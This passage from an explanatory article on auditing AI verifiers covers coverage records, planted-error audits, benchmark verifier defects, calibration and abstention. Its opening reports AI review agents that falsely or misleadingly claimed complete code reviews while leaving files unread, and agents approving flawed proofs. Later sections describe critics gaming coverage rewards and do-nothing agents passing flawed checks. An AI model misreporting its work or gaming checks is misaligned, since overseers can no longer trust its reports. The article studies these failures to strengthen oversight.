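| Claude Opus 5 | 87 | That it had read 74 line by line, with a count for each folder | 2 of 3 |

Smyth and colleagues classify Gemini's report as a failure to disclose the gap, not as a false claim, because "cross-checked" doesn't clearly mean "read". A reader of the report still wouldn't know about the 219 unopened files. In another review, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had listed and compiled all 221 code modules, but compiling a module doesn't show its code to the model, and the model hadn't read 85 of them.

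The agents reported 83.2% of planted defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, but only 1.8% when they hadn't. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while runs that opened every file missed 32.4%.

Agents can open a file without inspecting it properly. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read fewer than half the lines. Agents also missed defects in lines they had read. In a separate test with a single faulty proof, some runs restated the bad step correctly without mentioning the change, then approved the proof.

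In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, requiring agents to delegate part of the reading to subagents raised the share of planted defects they reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs (calculated from the published counts), because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

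The study covers only five deliberately demanding tasks, so the rates may be lower in shorter reviews. But comparing a report with a tool log works for a review of any length and doesn't require knowing where the faults are.

### Keeping a coverage record

A coverage record lists what a review was supposed to examine and the evidence that it did so. The procedure below is a proposal that combines the findings above, and it has four steps:

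1. List the requirements and, for each one, the kinds of error that would violate it. Work from the original request, not from the generator's output, and include anything that ought to be present.
2. Have the checking model record what it examined for each item and how, for example by reading a file, searching for a word or running a test. The entry should also name any reference or premise it relied on.
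3. Compare these entries with the tool log.
4. Report every item without supporting evidence as unchecked, whatever the overall verdict.

The list in step 1 limits what the later steps can find. A list for proofs that covers only correctness will miss differences in clarity and length, which *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) found among correct proofs. Similarly, the medical rubrics described earlier largely ignored false statements. Someone other than the generator should therefore write or approve the list.

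Here is an invented example. A generator writes code that refunds payments, in four files with 280 lines in total. The client's request has four requirements:

- A customer's refunds must not exceed the original payment.
- Only administrators may issue refunds.
- Amounts must have the right number of decimal places for their currency.
- Every refund must leave an entry in the audit log.

A critic reviewing the code reports that it checked all four files and found no issues. The table compares its entries with the tool log.

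| Possible error | Critic's entry | Tool log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund exceeds the payment | Read the refund file | All 80 lines opened | Examined by reading |
| Several partial refunds together exceed the payment | None | All 80 lines opened | Unchecked |
| Someone other than an administrator can issue a refund | Read the permissions file | 20 of 60 lines opened | 40 lines unchecked |
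| An amount has the wrong number of decimal places | Reviewed the currency file | A search for "round" returned 3 of 100 lines | Unchecked apart from those 3 lines |
| A refund leaves no audit entry | Confirmed that the audit file writes one | The 40-line file never opened | Unchecked |

The critic opened three of the four files (75%) but saw only 103 of the 280 lines (37%), and its log contains evidence of a complete check for only one of the five possible errors. A single coverage figure can therefore mislead readers who don't know what it counts. Even a perfect log of what the critic read would not reveal that partial refunds went unchecked, because the critic read the relevant file without considering that kind of error.

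The search for "round" also wouldn't reveal a currency missing from the code's table of decimal places. To check for missing currencies, the critic would have to compare the table with a trusted list of currencies and name the list in its entry. If the list might be out of date, the critic should note that in the entry.

"Examined by reading" means only that the critic had the chance to find an error. Measuring how often it finds one requires tests with planted errors. A high confidence score doesn't justify marking an unchecked row as checked, since a verifier can give high scores to wrong judgments.

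Rewarding a critic for coverage would give it a new way to game the reward. If the score counted the lines in the tool log, a critic could print all four files with one command and get the full score without analysing any of them. The log is more useful for finding gaps than as a training target.

For this review, the report to the client would say that the critic found no error in the limit on single refunds. It would list partial refunds, the audit log, most of the currency file and 40 lines of the permissions file as unchecked. A person or a second critic could then start with the 177 unread lines and the question about partial refunds.

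## Auditing a verifier with known errors

An auditor can measure how often a checking model recognises faults by planting errors, much as OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs to train CriticGPT. The audit has six steps:

1. List the kinds of error that matter for the task, and decide how many of each to plant.
2. Take an output that an expert or an exact check has found sound, and plant one fault in it.
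3. Make a control by editing the same output in a way that leaves it sound.
4. Shuffle the flawed outputs and the controls, and give them to the verifier one at a time without saying which is which.
5. For each kind of error, count the faults detected, the controls rejected and the cases with no verdict.
6. Repeat the audit after any training that changes the verifier or the generator.

For example, a correct solution to the fraction problem contains the line 5x = 6x − 14. The flawed version could say 5x = 6x − 7 and conclude that x = 7, while the control could call the numerator n instead of x. An unedited original would be a weaker control, because a verifier might react to signs of editing. Planting one fault at a time makes a rejection easier to interpret. If the auditor also changed the conclusion back to x = 14, the two errors would cancel out, and a rejection wouldn't show which one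 the verifier had noticed.

It can be hard to make sure that a planted fault is a real fault. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shortened or corrupted reference solutions from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered versions. On inspection, 34 of those 44 still met every requirement, including 15 in which the change had no effect on the result. The tests therefore missed 10 of 99 flawed versions, or about 10%. Counting all 44 accepted versions as misses would have given a rate of 33%.

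### Planted faults in security reasoning

In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) planted faults in explanations of security bugs. A language model checks whether part of a C or C++ program contains a vulnerability, such as using memory after releasing it. In one example, the model correctly reports this bug but attributes it to the wrong function, because an outdated comment suggests that this function releases the memory.

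The VERA tool makes the model write its reasoning in fixed fields for the variables and memory operations, each change in the memory's state, the vulnerabilities found, and the verdict. Eight checks then look for eight kinds of flaw. Ordinary programs do most of the checking, and a language model handles the parts that need interpretation. The fixed fields also make it easy to plant faults, since a script can delete a step or reverse a verdict.

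To test whether eight kinds of error were enough, Hu and colleagues had three language models list any errors in 3,000 unaltered records. All but 21 of the 41,365 reported errors fitted one of the eight kinds. The list therefore covers nearly all the errors those models detect, but it could still lack a kind that all three miss.

The team then made 2,768 altered records from Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning. They compared VERA with judges that used a language model for all eight checks. The table covers the six checks that VERA runs mainly in code. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate, each as a range across five vulnerability classes.

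| Planted fault | VERA | GPT-4.1 judge | Mistral Large judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable or operation wrong or missing | 53–68%; 0% | 53–75%; 3–15% | 98–100%; 0–2% |
| Reference to an undeclared path through the code | 100%; 0% | 68–75%; 0–3% | 99–100%; 9–26% |
| Evidence from code that can never run | 44–91%; 0% | 20–35%; 0% | 100%; 15–22% |
| Reasoning step added or dropped | 59–71%; 0% | 10–44%; 2–11% | 94–100%; 0–1% |
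| State changes in the wrong order | 100%; 1–5% | 0–50%; 5–16% | 100%; 0–1% |
| Verdict contradicts the analysis | 100%; 0–2% | 86–100%; 0% | 89–100%; 14–19% |

A single average would hide most of the variation between error types. The GPT-4.1 judge caught nearly all contradictory verdicts but fewer than half of the altered reasoning steps. VERA caught 59–71% of altered steps according to the paper's table, though the text overstates this as 91.5%. When VERA relied on GPT-4.1 to find unsupported assumptions, it caught only 20–47% of them.

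The false-alarm rates are less informative because they come from records with a different planted fault rather than from clean controls. Hu and colleagues also preferred to plant faults in records that VERA had already passed, which helps to explain VERA's low false-alarm rates. The Mistral judge's near-perfect results on altered steps also need a clean control, because the same model reported incomplete reasoning in 97% of ordinary free-form explanations when it applied the eight checks to them. The scoring of planted faults excluded errors present before the alteration. If those included errors the judge had wrongly reported, the count would have missed many of its false alarms.

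In VERA's unaltered records from six models, the verdict did not follow from the analysis in 64% of cases where it was correct and 59% of cases where it was wrong. In both groups, 39% of records had wrong state changes and 31% had missing steps. On these figures, a correct verdict is almost no evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound.

However, the rates would also be equal if VERA were reacting to something unrelated to the quality of the reasoning, such as how a model fills in the fields. Experts could settle this by reviewing a random sample of VERA's flags. The paper's human review covers free-form explanations instead. Two experts found that 19% to 34% of these, depending on the model, relied on claims that the supplied code couldn't confirm.

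### Why F1 rewards flagging everything

A planted-error audit usually contains far more flawed outputs than ordinary work does, and this can distort the score. F1, which combines precision and recall, is

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of faults detected, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of faults missed. Sound outputs that the verifier correctly passes don't appear in the formula.

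*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) evaluates ways to check optimization models, which are planning problems that a language model has turned into equations for a solver. Li and Hai's tests change a number in the problem, solve it again, and check whether the answer moves in a direction that the number's role allows. For instance, a larger budget can never make the best plan worse. On 132 optimization models with a planted error and 60 sound ones, they compared these tests with language-model judges and a simpler program that flags a model if its answer barely moves.

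| Checker | Type | Detected | False alarms | F1 | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | Program | 100% | 100% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | Learned | 87.1% | 53.3% | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Simpler program | Program | 78.8% | 56.7% | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Li and Hai's solver tests | Program | 47.7% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 judge | Learned | 43.2% | 1.7% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
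| DeepSeek-V4-flash, five votes | Learned | 93.2% | 11.7% | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The first row and both scores for DeepSeek-V4-flash are calculations. Flagging everything gets a higher F1 than the solver tests because 69% of the models in the comparison are flawed. If only 5% were flawed, flagging everything would score about 0.10. Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, doesn't depend on this proportion. It is 0 for any checker that ignores the output, whether it flags everything, nothing or a random half.

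Youden's J isn't enough for choosing a verifier for a particular job, because it weights the two error rates equally. If 50 of 1,000 models were flawed, the DeepSeek judge would catch about 47 but also flag about 111 sound ones. The solver tests would catch 24 with no false alarms. Which is better depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed flaw.

The solver tests avoid false alarms only when they are given the role of every number. When a language model extracted the roles from the text, the tests flagged 155 of 562 models that had produced the right answer. About 77% of those flags came from extraction mistakes, and the rest identified models with real defects.

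Detection also varied by error type. In a larger audit of 6,947 planted errors, the solver tests caught every model that maximised what it should have minimised, 73% of reversed constraints and 43% of omitted constraints. Without a full description of the problem's structure, they caught none of the omissions. As Li and Hai's theory predicted, the tests never detected a planted change that doubled the whole objective. Doubling the objective doesn't affect which plan is best, so counting it as a missed error understates how well the tests work.

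*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure, multiplied by 100, to score verifier programs written by language models. The benchmark has 222 tasks, with 1,566 valid solutions and 3,427 invalid ones. A program that rejected every solution would be right 69% of the time but score 0. Of the 19 models run in the same agent software, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1. Its programs accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones.

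Programs from all 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. In the records Yin and colleagues analysed, 88–96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Testing such a program on one solution known to be valid would reveal the fault, but the models' own tests often lacked a valid solution or repeated the program's mistaken assumption. For a banking task, GPT-6 Astra left a harmless lookup off its list of permitted tools, and its program rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's own test solution didn't use the lookup, and the program had rejected that too.

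### How many errors to plant

A perfect result on a small audit is weak evidence. If a verifier catches all n planted errors, the highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

| Planted errors, none missed | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

One miss raises the limit from 14% to 22% with 20 errors, and from 5% to 8% with 60. The same formula applies to controls. If a verifier passes all 60 controls, it could still reject 5% of sound outputs. In the earlier example with 950 sound outputs and 50 flawed ones, that would be about 48 false alarms, almost one for every flawed output.

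These limits apply to each kind of error separately. Sixty errors spread over eight kinds leave seven or eight of each, and a verifier that catches all eight errors of one kind could still miss 31% of that kind. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5% for all eight kinds at once, an auditor would need to test the verifier on about 99 errors of each kind and find no misses.

The errors also have to be reasonably independent. Sixty copies of one units error, in solutions that differ only in their numbers, provide little more information than a few copies. The auditor should vary the problem, the position of the error and the surrounding text.

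Planting errors takes work, but it is much faster than waiting for natural misses. In the earlier example, about 1.2% of the outputs that the verifier passed were flawed. An auditor would have to read about 250 passed outputs for a 95% chance of finding even one flaw, and would learn little from one flaw about which kinds the verifier misses.

### Searching for counterexamples

An auditor can also search for wrong outputs that a verifier accepts. One way is fuzzing, a standard software testing method that generates many altered inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applies fuzzing to reward programs before any model trains on them. The programs check arithmetic answers, tool calls written in JSON (a structured text format) and short Python functions.

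Ray wrote a buggy and a strict version of each reward program and ran both on the same altered answers. An answer that the buggy version accepts and the strict one rejects is a possible exploit, and the search alters it further to find more. The buggy versions accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong functions, while the strict versions accepted none. Ray planted the bugs and chose the alterations, so these rates don't estimate how often real reward programs fail.

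The method is more useful for deciding what to fix. For tool calls, checking the tool's name lowered false acceptances from 87% to 75%, and checking the values passed to it lowered them to 37%. In 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, searching a fixed pool of answers turned up an exploit within two attempts.

Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. Some developers would want to accept those, so this is partly a disagreement about the rules. Another checker, jsonschema, couldn't parse any of 80 wrong tool calls and so accepted none of them, which an audit that didn't count missing verdicts would have scored as perfect.

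Auditors could run the same kind of search on a learned verifier, since the search needs only the verifier's verdicts. But the strict version would be hard to replace, because for an original proof, a mathematician would have to decide whether each accepted output was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues audited the official verifiers of six agent benchmarks and counted a defect only after running a counterexample on the real verifier. The counterexample could be a wrong solution that it accepts or a correct one that it rejects. Their audit of Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult computer tasks, shows how much this rule matters. A language model read the verifiers' code and reported 723 suspected defects, and a second model tried to refute them. Of the 158 that survived, the team tested 70:

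- 36 were confirmed.
- 2 were refuted.
- 1 test failed to run.
- 31 were inconclusive, because the reference solution itself didn't get full marks.

The confirmed defects affected 27 of the 82 tasks. Including the untested suspicions would have raised this to 62.

| Benchmark | Official verifier | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Program | 82 | 27 |
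| τ²-bench | Program | 146 | 57 |
| DeepSWE | Program | 106 | 36 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Program | 33 | 6 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Program | 39 | 3 |
| MCP-Atlas | Learned | 500 | 72 with changing verdicts; 47 where it rejected a correct paraphrase |

The team could test only 33 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks and 39 of the 70 TB-Science tasks that the paper lists. The defects in programs were often simple omissions. On 23 τ²-bench tasks, an agent that did nothing received full marks. In Agents' Last Exam, one verifier accepted a data-processing job that had assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

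MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its judge, which can fail in ways that a program normally doesn't. The judge's instructions allowed numbers to be off by up to 5%, yet it failed answers off by 4% on 100 tasks and passed answers off by 6% on 40. It also changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it scored the same input twice. An audit of a learned verifier therefore has to run each case several times, whereas one run is usually enough for a program.

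Zhang and colleagues also test the audit material. For two of the benchmarks, they delete one check from the official program and see whether any verdict changes. If none does, the material contains no example of the fault that check was meant to catch. A learned verifier has no separate checks to delete, but an auditor can still confirm that the material exposes trivial verifiers that accept everything, reject everything or accept only the reference solution. Yin and colleagues include this test in their screening.

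### Spot checks and several verifiers

Once a verifier is in use, a team can either have people check a random sample of its decisions or add more verifiers. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how much a single verifier can miss. They studied systems in which a cheap model answers every question and a verifier decides which answers to replace with a stronger model's. They had the answer key for every maths problem but did not give it to the verifier.

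In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered GSM8K questions, with GPT-4o mini as the verifier. As the team trained the Qwen model on corrected versions of its rejected answers, the error rate estimated from the verifier's own judgements stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, but the gap was present from the start.

A small random sample would very likely have shown that the error rate was well above 3%. A sample of 100 delivered answers would contain eight or more errors about 98% of the time if the true rate were 14%, but only about 1% of the time if it were 3%.

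A stronger verifier accepted fewer wrong answers but cost more. On hard MATH problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. These figures imply that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

Rajput and colleagues also argue that training on rejected answers can't directly correct the errors a verifier accepts. In their theory, the delivered error rate levels off near the initial error rate times the share of errors the verifier initially accepts. For the 39% and 42% above, that would be about 16%. They support this limit with a proof and a simulation on synthetic data. Their real experiments couldn't test it because training made the cheap models worse.

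Adding verifiers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose three verifiers each miss 42% of flawed answers, and an answer must pass all three. If their misses are independent, about 7% of flawed answers get through. If 30% of flawed answers are of a kind that all three miss, about 30% get through. A fourth or fifth verifier that also misses those answers would barely lower that figure and would add false alarms.

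A planted-error audit can measure the overlap between verifiers if they all judge the same cases. Li and Hai did this with their solver tests and the DeepSeek judge, which work in completely different ways. Of the 108 planted errors left after excluding two kinds that the solver tests can't detect, both checkers caught 62, the judge alone caught 43, and the solver tests alone caught one. The solver tests caught little that the judge missed, although an engineer can act on their flags with more confidence than on the judge's.

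If a person checks a random 5% of accepted answers, about 95% of false acceptances still get through. But the sample gives an unbiased estimate of how many there are, even when every verifier shares a blind spot, provided that the person can recognise the errors. A team could therefore use dissimilar verifiers to reduce errors and random spot checks to measure how many remain. The team can also use the labels from those checks to correct the generator's training, as in the audit method of Moya and colleagues.

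### Repeating the audit after training

Repeating the same audit is useful after retraining the verifier. If only the generator has changed, the results will be the same apart from chance variation. In the earlier replicator example, an audit that planted only plain errors would still measure a 10% miss rate at time 60, even though by then the verifier accepts nearly all of the generator's wrong answers.

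After the generator trains, the auditor needs new outputs from it. One approach is to randomly sample the outputs that the verifier now accepts, add some of the highest-scoring ones, and have an expert or an exact check label them all. If a new kind of error turns up, the auditor can plant it in other outputs to measure how often the verifier misses it. The highest-scoring outputs may reveal exploits sooner, but the auditor needs the random sample to estimate how common they are.

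A verifier also needs a new audit when the generator changes, even if the new generator never trained against it. Rajput and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, used as a verifier on GSM8K, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were harder to spot. An audit based on the smaller model's errors would have badly underestimated how often the verifier accepted the larger model's wrong answers.

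Planting more errors doesn't show how a verifier handles kinds of error that aren't on the auditing team's list. The team could get some idea of this risk by asking a second group to write its own list without seeing the first. If the verifier does much worse on the second group's errors, the first list was probably too narrow. The team should also withhold some of the audit material from anyone who trains the verifier, because training on the planted errors would raise the audit score without necessarily improving detection of other errors.

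## Letting a verifier abstain

An audit measures a verifier's errors but doesn't prevent them. One way to reduce them is to let the verifier abstain, passing the case to a stronger verifier or a person instead of giving a verdict. A developer can add abstention after training, by accepting only verdicts above a confidence threshold, or during training, by including abstention among the actions the reward function scores. Both approaches depend on how well the verifier's confidence tracks its mistakes.

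### Calibration

A verifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b. Suppose a verifier gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 with 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

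A low ECE isn't enough to make abstention useful, because confidence also has to be lower on wrong verdicts than on right ones. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, a verifier that passes everything with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, since 95% of its verdicts are right. But its confidence is the same for every output, so it can't be used to identify the 50 wrong verdicts.

### Error rate and judged share

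Requiring a verifier to be more confident before it gives a verdict usually lowers the error rate among the cases it judges. It also lowers the judged share, the proportion of cases that get a verdict. The table gives invented results for a verifier on 500 cases where the right verdict is known.

| Confidence required | Cases judged | Judged share | Wrong verdicts | Error among judged cases | 95% upper bound on that error |
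|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 20% | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 40% | 5 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 60% | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 80% | 28 | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| None | 500 | 100% | 60 | 12.0% | 14.7% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the verifier is wrong on 12 of the 300 cases it judges (4%), or 12 of all 500 cases (2.4%). A verifier can easily lower the second figure by abstaining more. One that judged only 50 cases and got 12 of them wrong would also have an error rate of 2.4% over all cases, although 24% of its verdicts would be wrong. Anyone who acts on a verifier's verdicts needs to know the error rate among the cases it judged.

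The last column allows for luck. Twelve errors in 300 might come from a verifier whose true error rate is above 4%. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the error rate p at which 12 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

P(Binomial(300, p) ≤ 12) = 0.05

The solution is about 6.4%. (With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, the formula used earlier for audits.) To support a target of 5%, the verifier could make at most 8 errors in 300.

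### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use this bound to choose a threshold. Their verifiers pick the better of two responses, and a verdict counts as right if it matches the majority of human annotators. The method has four steps:

1. Measure confidence. The system prompts the verifier five times, each time with five examples of preferences from a different annotator. Confidence is the average probability of the chosen verdict over the five prompts, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree.
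2. Collect a calibration set, in most of the experiments 500 comparisons with human labels.
3. Start with the strictest threshold and compute the upper bound on the error among judged cases. Loosen the threshold step by step, stop when the bound exceeds the target, and keep the last threshold that passed.
4. On a new case, accept the verdict if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise pass the case to a stronger verifier with its own threshold. If the strongest one isn't confident enough either, abstain.

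With the invented results above, a target of 8% would lead to a threshold of 0.80, and the verifier would judge 60% of cases. A target of 5% would rule out 0.90, where the bound is 5.2%, so the threshold would be 0.95 and the verifier would judge only 20%.

The fixed order in step 3 matters. If a developer could pick any threshold whose bound happened to pass, every extra threshold would be another chance to get lucky. With a fixed order, the search can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, and the probability of that is at most δ, the chance of failure the developer has agreed to. For a target error rate α, the guarantee is

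P(error among judged cases ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the draw of the calibration set. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

Jung and colleagues set δ to 10% and tested the method on 1,000 random splits of Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They aimed for 85% agreement with people.

| Method | Judged share | Splits that met the target |
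|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with the threshold set at 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, with the threshold chosen by observed error | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Full method | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second row shows what goes wrong when a verifier's confidence is assumed to be accurate. The third row shows why the bound is needed, because a threshold that just meets the target on the calibration set misses it on new cases almost half the time.

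The full method used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as verifiers, so the percentages are dated, but the procedure works with any model. Only 17.5% of the judged cases needed GPT-4, but prompting five times made the method cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With a single prompt, the method cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still judged 60.9% of cases.

Simulating annotators improved GPT-4's calibration on a set of chatbot comparisons. Its expected calibration error was 0.217 when the team used the probability of its verdict as the confidence, and 0.095 with simulated annotators. When the examples carried random labels, the error was still only 0.113, so about 85% of the improvement came from averaging over varied prompts and the rest from imitating real people.

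The cases on which the system abstained were also harder for people. Annotators agreed with each other 81.5% of the time on those cases and 90.2% of the time on the cases it judged. Abstention thus picked out comparisons that were partly a matter of taste. But a verifier can miss an error in a proof or a program even when the question is unambiguous.

### Looking for evidence before abstaining

A verifier may be uncertain only because it lacks a fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let the verifier search the web before it abstains. Their verifiers, models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, judge whether an answer to a factual question is right without seeing the reference answer. If the first verdict is too uncertain, the system searches for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the verifier again. It accepts the second verdict if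 that verdict meets a second threshold, and otherwise abstains.

The table gives the judged share at a target error rate of 20%, for answers written by Qwen3-8B.

| Verifier | Question set | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 87% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Natural Questions | 7% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 40% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | PopQA | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 0% | 14% |

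A 20% error rate is lenient for a verifier. At a 5% target, no verifier judged more than 21% of cases on any of the four question sets, even with search. In 14% to 29% of cases, search results left the verifier less certain.

The guarantee is weaker than it appears because Badshah and colleagues prove it for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but their system tries many pairs and keeps the one that judges the most cases. They also report a stricter variant that corrects for this search by dividing δ by the number of pairs. In the main results, the average error over 100 random splits stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of verifier, answering model and question set. An average can meet the target even when many splits miss it, so a better test of this kind of guarantee is the share of splits that meet it, which Jung and colleagues report. The verdicts treated as correct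 in the main results came from another language model, which compared each answer with the reference, so the measured error includes that model's mistakes.

### When the cases change

New cases often differ from the calibration set. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) measured how this affects the guarantee. Seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters solved GSM8K problems, and simple classifiers used each model's token probabilities or internal activations to estimate whether a solution was right. Balaji set thresholds on GSM8K, with the model's own error rate there as the target, and then applied them to other tasks, such as science and commonsense questions.

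The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the error rate among all answers to the new task was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. The excess was as large as 28 percentage points. At the median, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the rate among all answers to the new task. If a model got 40% of a new task wrong, for example, the threshold would typically reduce the error rate only to about 38%.

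Milder changes did less damage. Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from one group of chatbots and tested on responses from another, and the method still met its target in more than 90% of splits. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, when more than half of the top three pages had changed, and average error stayed below the target. But in both tests, the questions came from the same source as before.

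Selecting answers by the verifier's score is another change that can break the calibration guarantee. Balaji had two of the models write 32 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest score, using a threshold calibrated on single solutions. Four combinations of model and classifier accepted answers often enough for their error to be measured. Error among accepted answers rose past the target in three of them, going from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target in the worst, and stayed at about 0.7 times the target in the combination with the strongest classifier. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same effect when their verifier chose among too many candidates. Calibrating on selected solutions restores the guarantee, but in three of the four combinations the verifier then judged 0.5% of answers or less and abstained on the rest. Reinforcement learning against the verifier would presumably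 make the problem worse, so a developer would need new calibration labels after training the generator.

### Guarantees that hold because nothing is judged

Sometimes no threshold passes the test, and the system abstains on everything. The guarantee counts this as a success because no judged case is wrong. As a result, it can hold overall while being unreliable whenever the system does find a threshold. Balaji shows that the chance that an accepted threshold is bad can be as high as

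δ / P(some threshold passes)

If δ is 10% and a threshold passes in only 20% of calibration sets, up to half of the accepted thresholds could miss the target. In one simulation, a threshold passed in 0.4% of calibration sets and missed the target in 69% of those. The misses were usually small, with a median error 4% to 12% above the target in most settings.

Small calibration sets make such empty results common. If a developer tests G thresholds and splits δ evenly among them, even a verifier that makes no errors must judge at least

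log(G/δ) / −log(1 − α)

calibration cases before a threshold can pass. With 20 thresholds and δ at 10%, that is 51 cases for a 10% target and 104 for a 5% target. If 5% of the judged cases are wrong, the 10% target takes about 195. These numbers count only judged cases, so at a judged share of 30% the developer would have to label about 650.

Balaji's remedy is to fix the thresholds before calibration and test them in order, starting with one loose enough for the minimum number of cases to be judged. With a target of three-quarters of the model's usual error rate, a threshold passed in 28% of calibration sets, up from 10%. The average share of cases judged rose from 5% to 16%, which is still low.

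### Controlling error as results come in

A fixed calibration set is a poor fit for a model that keeps changing. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a hospital whose question-answering model gets an update every week. No more than 5% of the answers it releases may fail a rule-based check of dosages, contraindications and citations. Their method keeps a running score for each possible confidence threshold, starting at 1. After every answer that the threshold would release, the score is multiplied by

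1 − λ · (f − 0.05)

where f is 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 if it passes, and λ sets how quickly the score reacts. With λ at 0.5, a pass multiplies the score by 1.025 and a failure by 0.525. If the true failure rate never fell below 5%, the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore look at the score after every answer, and treat the threshold as safe once the score reaches 20. That takes 122 passes in a row, and each failure cancels about 26 passes. (These figures are for one threshold. Testing several raises the bar.)

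The method is most useful when the result of the check arrives after release, because with an earlier result the hospital could block the answers that fail. The method also needs assumptions about how fast the model changes. Khosravi and Huo stress that the guarantee covers only what the check tests, so a harmful recommendation that breaks none of the rules counts as a pass.

### When abstaining pays

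The methods so far leave the verifier's weights alone. A developer can instead train the verifier to abstain, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong verdict. If the verdict has a probability q of being right, its expected reward is

q − L · (1 − q)

This is positive only when q is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 4 at 80% and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

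Penalties that make a model abstain in question answering may not make a verifier abstain. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that the common rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer set the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. When a question has many possible answers, a model's best guess is often less than 50% likely to be right. But a verifier that chooses between "sound" and "flawed" always has at least 50% confidence in one of them, so it would never abstain if it maximised this reward.

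A verifier can also have separate penalties for false acceptances and false alarms. (This extension and its figures are not from a source.) Suppose the penalty is 9 for a false acceptance and 1 for a false alarm, and p is the probability that the output is sound. The verifier should pass the output when p is above 90%, reject it when p is below 50%, and abstain in between. These penalties suit a security check, where a missed vulnerability does far more harm than an unnecessary warning.

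### How training collapses into abstention

A verifier that maximised this reward would abstain only below the threshold, but training may not produce such a verifier. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can end up abstaining on everything. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half of the cases are easy, with a 90% chance of a right verdict, half are hard, with a 50% chance, and the penalty L is 4.

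| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Judge everything | −0.50 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 |
| Judge only the easy cases | 0.25 |

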